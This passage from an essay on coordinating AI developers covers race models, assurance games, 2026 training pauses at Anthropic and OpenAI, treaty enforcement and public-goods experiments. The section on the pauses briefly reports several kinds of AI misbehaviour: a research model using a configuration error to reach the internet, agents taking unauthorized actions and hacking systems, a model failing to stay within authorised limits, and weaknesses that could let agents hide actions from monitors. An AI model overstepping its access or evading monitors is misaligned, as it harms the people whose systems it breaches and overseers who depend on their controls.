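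Liability rules could lead equipment owners to pay for some of the defences instead. Buterin suggests that if an AI system hacks someone's equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner could be liable. Banks, laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to improve their security before an attack. But these owners, too, might be unable to pay the full damages, so the rule would work better for moderate precautions than for very expensive ones.

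### When dangerous capabilities spread too

The main objection to dispersing power is that it may also disperse the means of attack. Governments can at least watch ten companies that control a model capable of designing a pandemic virus, but if anyone can download the model, a single malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about nuclear bombs that are easy to make.

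Supporters reply that the same technology also helps defenders. A hospital can use a capable model to find weaknesses in its software before a criminal does, and one repair can protect every hospital that installs it. A developer will also find it harder to hide a flaw or a secret loyalty in a model if many researchers can examine it, and users won't have to rely on one official to investigate.

This reply is fairly persuasive for computer security, although many organisations install patches late. It is much less persuasive for biology, where an attacker might need only one successful virus, while defenders would have to detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. The filters and testers in Buterin's story would help defenders, but only if people install them before the attack. The order in which capabilities and defences arrive therefore matters as much as how widely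 each spreads.

*d/acc* accepts much of the objection. Buterin criticises people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence, because a world that favours attackers faces a constant risk of catastrophe, and frightened people may accept a protector who never gives up power. On this view, spreading dangerous capabilities carelessly could lead to the central control that supporters of decentralisation wanted to avoid.

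One especially compelling criticism of his 2023 programme, he thought, was that defences could take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would contain a lock that stopped them working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company or army.

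This is a surprisingly strong central power for an advocate of decentralisation to accept, though it is narrow, because its holders could stop everyone but couldn't use the chips themselves or choose a winner. But any one of the three bodies could halt the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, and might demand something in return for its signature. Buterin sees both the lock and liability as temporary, because he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

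### Decentralisation within constitutional limits

In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, quoted at length in the blog post *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers proposes a more permanent division of labour. He thinks most questions about AI concern how people use it, and that people who understand each field should answer them. For example, doctors' professional bodies could govern AI in medicine, and universities could govern it in research. States, alone or together, would handle a few problems that no profession can solve, such as protecting the most capable models from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Explicit constitutional rules would limit each body's authority and allow others to step in if that body fails.

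Chalmers rejects proposals to move authority from companies and regulators to affected communities if they don't explain when expertise is legitimate or how to prevent capture. He also concedes that a handful of laboratories would still control the most powerful models, however many professional bodies there were. But those bodies can make the laboratories "satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator". This would help against misuse in hospitals and schools, but much less against a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory, which a state would have to stop.

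*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to the values that AI systems should promote. It calls for "many legitimate centers of oversight rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint", so that communities can adapt AI to their own ideas of a good life. There is a good case for letting communities disagree about how an AI tutor should teach, because one school's choice needn't endanger another's pupils. The same reasoning doesn't support letting each community decide how much help with biological weapons a model may give.

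Constitutional limits would have to bind the central bodies too. One body might have the power to halt a training run but not to use the model, while another might inspect the laboratory and a court might hear appeals. Emergency powers could expire unless a legislature renewed them. Secret votes and rewards for whistleblowers, which Buterin suggests, would help keep these bodies independent by making it harder for their members to collude.

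Officials who set the threshold for central control would still have a lot of power. If they set it too high, a dangerous model could spread before anyone could stop it, and if they set it too low, they could gradually bring ordinary software under their control. Progress in AI makes the threshold harder to set, because a capability that only a few laboratories have now may soon be available to anyone with a computer. Unless defences improve at least as quickly, the central bodies will have to supervise more and more people to provide the same protection.

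## Are AI developers trapped, or waiting for assurance?

Supporters of voluntary agreements and supporters of a central authority often assume different games. If developers are in an assurance game, embedded evaluators and shared incident reports might give them enough confidence in one another to slow the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evaluators would only confirm to a developer that its rivals had slowed down and were easy to overtake. The developer would hold back only if a fine, a reward or something else changed its payoffs. Researchers have built formal models to work out which game fits, and the companies' conduct in 2026 is also evidence.

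### How cutting safety can win a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

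A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

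When µ = 2 and e = 1 and every team starts at complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 from its better chance of winning. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the team also loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, and neither has a reason to cut. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the loss is 0.002. All five keep cutting until safety falls to 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Extra teams raise the danger here because the gain from cutting stays the same, while each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own cuts.

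*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this model:

expected safety × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n].

Each of the five teams therefore has an expected payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all of them were completely safe. Promises couldn't remove this trap, but halving the enmity between the teams would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%.

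### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

The risk also depends on what the teams know. This table shows the risks averaged over the teams' randomly assigned capabilities, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
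| Every team's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts its safety, because it can win only by taking more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader were ahead by 0.3 and completely safe, the runner-up could overtake it by setting its own safety slightly more than 0.3 lower. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.3, because a rival with no precautions could then only draw level. A smaller lead forces the leader to lower its safety further, so the race is most dangerous when two teams are evenly matched.

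There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

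These results depend on the assumptions that each team chooses its safety level once, the winner takes everything, and no team can see a rival cutting corners and respond. The information that increases danger in the model is also about capability. An embedded evaluator who confirms that a rival kept its safety promises provides information about the rival's safety level, s, which no team in the model has when it chooses its own.

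The model also assumes that everyone understands the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger would rush even without rivals, so assurance wouldn't slow it down.

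### What changes when developers can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, below a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk λ per year of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

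If the risk is the same however far the leader is above the threshold, two cutoffs determine what the firms can do:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep to the threshold, and either outcome is an equilibrium.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the threshold, but an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium.

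As an invented example, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20% a year, and safety advances at half speed. The cutoffs are then 10% and 20% a year.

Below 10%, the firms aren't trapped, because they prefer racing to slowing down together. Racing together adds 10% a year to the growth of their profits. The public may still be much worse off, since the firms count only their own lost profits. People debating whether developers are trapped or waiting for assurance can easily miss this possibility.

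Between 10% and 20%, AI developers are in an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, then races again, it earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. At least with those numbers, a leader can try to start a slowdown and fail without losing much.

When firms see each other's progress immediately, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma returns if they can hide their best models. With the same invented rates (a 30% annual discount rate and a 12% disaster risk), pacing holds only if a firm's progress becomes visible within about 13 months. With an 11% risk, that limit falls to about six months.

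This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference comes from timing. When teams choose only once, knowing a rival's capability only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing race, that knowledge also deters breaches, because a firm can respond to them in time. By shortening the delay before firms can respond, evaluators could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as well as reassure developers who were already in one.

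Fudenberg and Koh optimistically assume that there are only two firms and that both agree about the risk. If one thought the risk was 15% a year and the other thought 8%, the first would want a joint slowdown and the second would want to race, whatever the first promised. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden models create no danger until a firm deploys them, which the attack on Hugging Face contradicts.

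Another assumption in the model is that safety advances at the same rate however fast the firms go, which may be too pessimistic about pacing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, so they make less safety progress before the next level arrives. If so, racing is riskier for the firms than the model implies, and they have more reason to slow down together.

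Older models show that it also matters who suffers the consequences of carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams pay extra and develop more slowly, but only unsafe teams risk disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a team's unsafe conduct and refuse its products, leaving it with nothing. Suppose two teams share a market worth 6 in proportion to their speed, cutting corners doubles a team's speed, and safety costs 0.5. Two safe teams earn 2.5 each. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, a team that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 4 if nobody discovers it, so it gains by doing so only if the chance of discovery is below 37.5%.

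### The conditions that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, approached the problem through five conditions that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each developer expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** developers gain a lot if all of them are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful developer loses little if the others rush.
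- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by rushing while the others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** developers lose a lot if all of them rush.

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help until a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from rushing makes being careful alongside careful rivals better than rushing alone. After that, the other conditions reduce how much trust a developer needs. In the earlier assurance game, for example, raising a careful developer's payoff from 0 to 0.5 when its rival rushes would reduce how likely the rival must be to take care, from one half to one third.

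Askell and colleagues thought some of the obstacles were misconceptions. Developers may focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what they all stand to gain or lose, or believe their interests conflict more than they do. If so, talking could solve part of the problem.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe, regardless of what other companies did. Under version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

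Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It said the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible. Anthropic now promises to publish a safety roadmap and have outsiders review its risk reports.

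Anthropic hoped other developers would copy its policy, and some did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks, an idea that later entered state law. But it didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments acted slowly. Companies were thus much more willing to adopt a framework than to accept a duty to stop.

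A company that expects its rivals to rush will rush in either game, so a developer in either could have made this change. Anthropic's stated reasons fit an assurance game better, since it objected to pausing alone. But a company that wanted more freedom could have given the same reasons, and until Anthropic's rivals act carefully, nobody can check how it would respond.

The change may also have made coordination harder. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing it in advance, but thinks people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them damaged trust between the companies. Such damage would matter most if developers are in an assurance game.

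When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June, it also explained why one might fail. Companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Fudenberg and Koh's work describes a similar problem with hidden models. In the same week as Anthropic's statement, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

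The LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* questions the claim that a company can't usefully pause alone. It argues that Anthropic's reasoning ignores many of the effects a one-sided pause could have. For example, a rival might catch up and then slow down too, as happens in the pacing equilibrium.

### The pauses that followed the incidents

Within months, both companies stopped some of their training without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI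 said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, and estimated that new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies were slowing parts of their work but "neither is stopping".

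In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

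These episodes count against the idea that competition prevents AI developers from delaying at all. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers would cooperate. Each pause followed a fault in the company's own systems, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers would have reasons to stop them even if it had no rivals. It could face lawsuits, investigations and new regulation, and lose customers' trust. Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI revenue, but selling an agent that exceeded its instructions might have cost it more.

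The pauses are therefore at least as consistent with concern about liability and reputation as with an assurance game. They were also short, and OpenAI resumed training once it had fixed the weaknesses it found, without agreement from anyone else. A rival would have had trouble checking whether those fixes had worked. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

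### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

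This is better evidence of a willingness to go first, since Anthropic wasn't repairing the damage from a recent accident. But the sacrifice may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues in the meantime. He expects a larger effect from the waiting period, which could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

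The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, but a brokerage had also begun recommending them, and they were already recovering from a fall below their offer price, as the Chinese edition of UA.News explains in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise therefore may not show that caution has become profitable or that the advantage from rushing is smaller than developers fear. The article also quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the developers because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, some of them may want to slow down to save money, and a joint slowdown would be easier to reach but would look more like a cartel.

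OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving to the next level. OpenAI wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules, because otherwise cautious companies would lose to careless ones. This position is consistent with waiting for assurance. But OpenAI didn't respond to the delay with one of its own, and it didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

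### What would tell the two games apart

An offer to slow down if others do would test whether developers are trapped or waiting for assurance much better than another one-sided pause would. Suppose the government allowed developers to negotiate a limit on pace, and evaluators could confirm within weeks whether each was keeping to it. Developers in an assurance game would have little reason to refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, some would refuse, or would sign and then speed up as soon as the evaluators confirmed that the others had slowed down. At present, a refusal is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer may simply be afraid of antitrust law.

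Whether AI developers are trapped or waiting for assurance is easier to judge from the leading companies than from those behind them. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the lagging firm races until it catches up, so a developer that is behind and training at full speed hasn't necessarily rejected cooperation. A better test is whether it slows down or overtakes when it catches up with a leader that has already slowed down.

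What companies ask of governments can also help show whether they are trapped or waiting for assurance. A developer that needs only assurance should want permission to negotiate and a reliable way to check on its rivals. One that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma should also want penalties that would apply to itself. Amodei has asked for both kinds of measure, which may mean he trusts some rivals but not all. Even if each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of waiting for assurance, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were.

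Company records could show what executives planned to do if a rival paused, and the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact might make some of those records public. Anthropic's own delay is a smaller test. It is due to end in January, and the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The case for an assurance game will be stronger if rivals slow down in the meantime without an accident of their own, and weaker if they start larger training runs to exploit the gap. Outsiders may struggle to tell which a company did if it has no embedded evaluators.

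## When promises hold without a central enforcer

Even if developers are willing to slow down when their rivals do, they still need an agreement that none of them would rather leave. Countries have long faced the same difficulty, because no court or police force can make a state keep a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. Barrett modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

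### Why a treaty may stop at three members

A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows why. Ten countries pollute a sea they share. A country that holds back loses 10 but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all ten hold back, each gains 40 and loses 10, a net gain of 30. But a country that holds back alone loses 10 and gains only 4, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

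| Countries holding back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets 2, and if one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. A treaty with four members isn't stable, because a country that leaves gets 12 instead of 6. It can expect the other three to continue, since they still gain 2 each. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member.

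The ten countries together get 90 from this treaty, out of a possible 300. If a hundred countries shared the sea, the treaty could still have at most three members and would achieve only 3% of what was possible. By the same logic, the coalition of five careful developers in Schelling's game could hold together if the remaining four would start rushing as soon as one left.

Four members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves, but carrying out the threat would leave each of the remaining three worse off by 2. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* makes the same point about coalitions in general, which punish a departing member by doing less and so harm themselves too. Theorists of repeated games have shown that patient players can sustain almost any level of cooperation with threats of this kind. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*,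 objects that this result assumes the parties never renegotiate, whereas countries often do. If the parties can renegotiate, full cooperation among three or more may be impossible to sustain.

He also concluded that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most. Suppose restraint costs each country 38 instead of 10. Full cooperation then gives each country a gain of only 2. But if one country left, the other nine would each lose 2 by continuing, so the treaty would end. All ten therefore stay. When restraint costs 10, full cooperation would give each country a gain of 30, but seven of them stay out.

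### How the Montreal Protocol got countries to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that haven't joined.

Suppose that in the example each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 1. A country that faces seven members gets 28 − 7, or 21, if it stays out and 32 − 10, or 22, if it joins. Joining becomes more attractive as more countries belong. When all ten are members, each gets 30, and a country that left would get 36 − 9, or 27. The trade ban makes the decision to join an assurance game, although cutting pollution without the ban would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

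A treaty can help countries reach the tipping point by taking effect only after a set number have ratified it. If there are ten countries and the threshold is eight, a country can ratify early without bearing the costs alone, and the other two will join once the ban takes effect. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

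A threshold for participation does much less when there is no penalty for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett (2008) concludes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that this requirement did little to change behaviour. Once Kyoto was in force, a country that stayed out could enjoy the benefits and lose nothing.

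Member countries never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have suited them. If members had stopped making CFCs while other countries carried on, production would have moved abroad, and members would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. This shift, which economists call leakage, usually makes free riding worse, but here it gave members a selfish reason to ban trade with non-members.

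The protocol also had a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, which made joining more attractive and the threat fairer. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. It also helped that ozone loss would have caused many deaths from skin cancer, that the substitutes were fairly cheap, and that the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements.

Parts of the Montreal Protocol's approach would be hard to apply to AI. Its negotiators had planned to ban products that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, and experts judged this impracticable. A ban on goods made with the help of a forbidden AI model would have the same problem, because a finished drug or computer program may carry no trace of the model that helped design it.

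### Joining is a different problem from complying

The Kyoto Protocol failed to secure either full participation or compliance. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30% above that target. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. But that country also had to agree to its own target for the next period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Canada later withdrew from the protocol.

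World Trade Organization rules leave punishment to the injured party. After the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the European Union won a ruling against them. It then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Enforcement by the injured party is easier in trade than in environmental protection or AI safety, because a tariff has a particular victim who gains by responding.

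Barrett argues that if a treaty can deter countries from leaving, it can easily deter smaller breaches, since the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. When Russia threatened to breach the Montreal Protocol, an implied threat to restrict its trade worked. But this reasoning applies only to breaches that others can see.

Suppose all ten countries in the example have joined. A member that complies gets 30, one that leaves openly gets 27, and one that secretly pollutes gets 36. If the others impose the trade ban on any member they catch cheating, cheating is worthwhile unless they catch more than two-thirds of cheaters. The ban is enough to make countries join, but it won't make them comply without good inspection.

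*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes three incentives that a demanding treaty needs: to ratify, to stay and to comply. It proposes a fund that rewards members for cutting emissions. A simpler version would be a deposit that a member forfeits if inspectors catch it cheating. A deposit of 6, added to the trade ban, would lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating from two-thirds to 40%. But if inspectors also wrongly punished one honest member in five, a country that complied could expect only 27, no more than it would get outside the treaty. A larger penalty therefore deters more cheating, but honest countries will stay away unless inspectors are more accurate.

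If negotiators ask for very little, every country may join and comply, but free riding then takes the form of weak promises instead of broken ones. Countries keep most of their treaty commitments, but that may be because many treaties require only what their members would have done anyway. If all six signatories keep the White House accord, which has no penalties, we will learn little about whether they would keep a limit on AI training.

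### What talk and punishment achieve in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of promises and penalties, which usually occur together in real agreements. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), put people in groups of eight that shared a resource. Each person divided tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource, where the returns fell as the group put more in. Groups that couldn't communicate earned about a fifth of the possible gain from the resource. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three-quarters, although nobody could enforce their agreements.

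Some groups sharing a resource could pay a fee to fine a member but couldn't talk. They used the resource somewhat better, but the fees and fines cost so much that they kept less than a tenth of the possible gain. The most successful groups talked once and chose their own system of fines. They kept about 90% of the possible gain, and hardly anyone broke the agreement.

Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that punishment could sustain cooperation without any discussion. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 in total. In some games, players could then see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. The table shows average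 contributions out of 20.

| | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round. If everyone had expected the others to be purely selfish, the threat of punishment should have had no effect in that round, because selfish players gain nothing by punishing when no rounds remain. But people were angry at free riders and paid to punish them. In those groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each point removed a tenth of that player's tokens for the round, both those kept and those earned from the project.

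The result depends on who punishes whom. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a very similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A punisher paid one token to take three from someone else. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Revenge was a likely reason, because people who had just lost tokens to punishment punished more of these contributors in the next round.

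When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Players cooperated less in cities where contributors were often punished. Punishment of contributors was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion, but a comparison of 16 student groups can't show that one causes the other.

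Herrmann and colleagues didn't tell players who had punished them. Rival companies would usually know who had punished them, and could strike back. When Nikiforakis let players retaliate, contributions fell towards zero at about the same rate as in games without punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that in a more realistic game, where returns weren't proportional to contributions, punishment between players didn't help, but letting them talk did.

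Agreeing on penalties beforehand may avoid some of these problems. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), 96% of groups agreed to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third added a way to enforce the agreement. Those that did had a median score of 397.5 tokens, against 357.7 for the others, and groups that coordinated their punishments did best. The groups chose their own systems, so the more cooperative ones may simply have been more willing to adopt penalties. These experiments support talking first, then giving the power to punish to a body that all the members have accepted.

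The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they knew the rules and could see exactly what had happened. AI companies have far more to gain from cheating and far better ways to hide it.

### A line that everyone can see

Fear of a shared disaster can take the place of penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

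Each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who bought none when the others bought their share saved €6 but lost €15 in the disaster that followed, so nobody had a reason to cheat. Eight of the ten groups reached the target. In each of the other two, one person fell far short of their pledge. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the target.

In other groups, the loss was €15 but the number of chips needed to avoid it was drawn at random between 100 and 200, and players learned the number only after buying. Once the group had 100 chips, each extra one cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 in all to its buyer and €2 to the group, so the fear of disaster no longer removed the prisoner's dilemma. On average, the groups proposed a target of 166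 chips but bought 77. All ten groups suffered the disaster, as did ten more that were uncertain about both the loss and the threshold.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation could survive when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people also cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

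Nobody knows which AI capability would make a loss of control likely. More research might narrow the range, but developers can also agree on a limit and forfeit something valuable if they train a model beyond it. The penalty would then start at a known point, even if nobody knows where the danger starts. Developers would need to agree on a reasonable limit, which is easier than agreeing on where disaster begins.

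### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Industries have tried both strong and weak versions of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can tell whether a control room is well run and know what problems its staff might try to hide.

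Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why US nuclear utilities took inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. Another major accident anywhere in the country could have led the public and regulators to close every plant. INPO graded each plant and kept its reports confidential, but its president showed the grades to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, utility by utility. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also gave utilities a financial stake in each other's safety, because the owners of other reactors have to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

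The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that could shut down plants, stood behind INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not act until the Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. The Commission had learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

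A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept its principles on safety and pollution. During the programme's first decade, however, members assessed their own progress, outsiders didn't see individual companies' results, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

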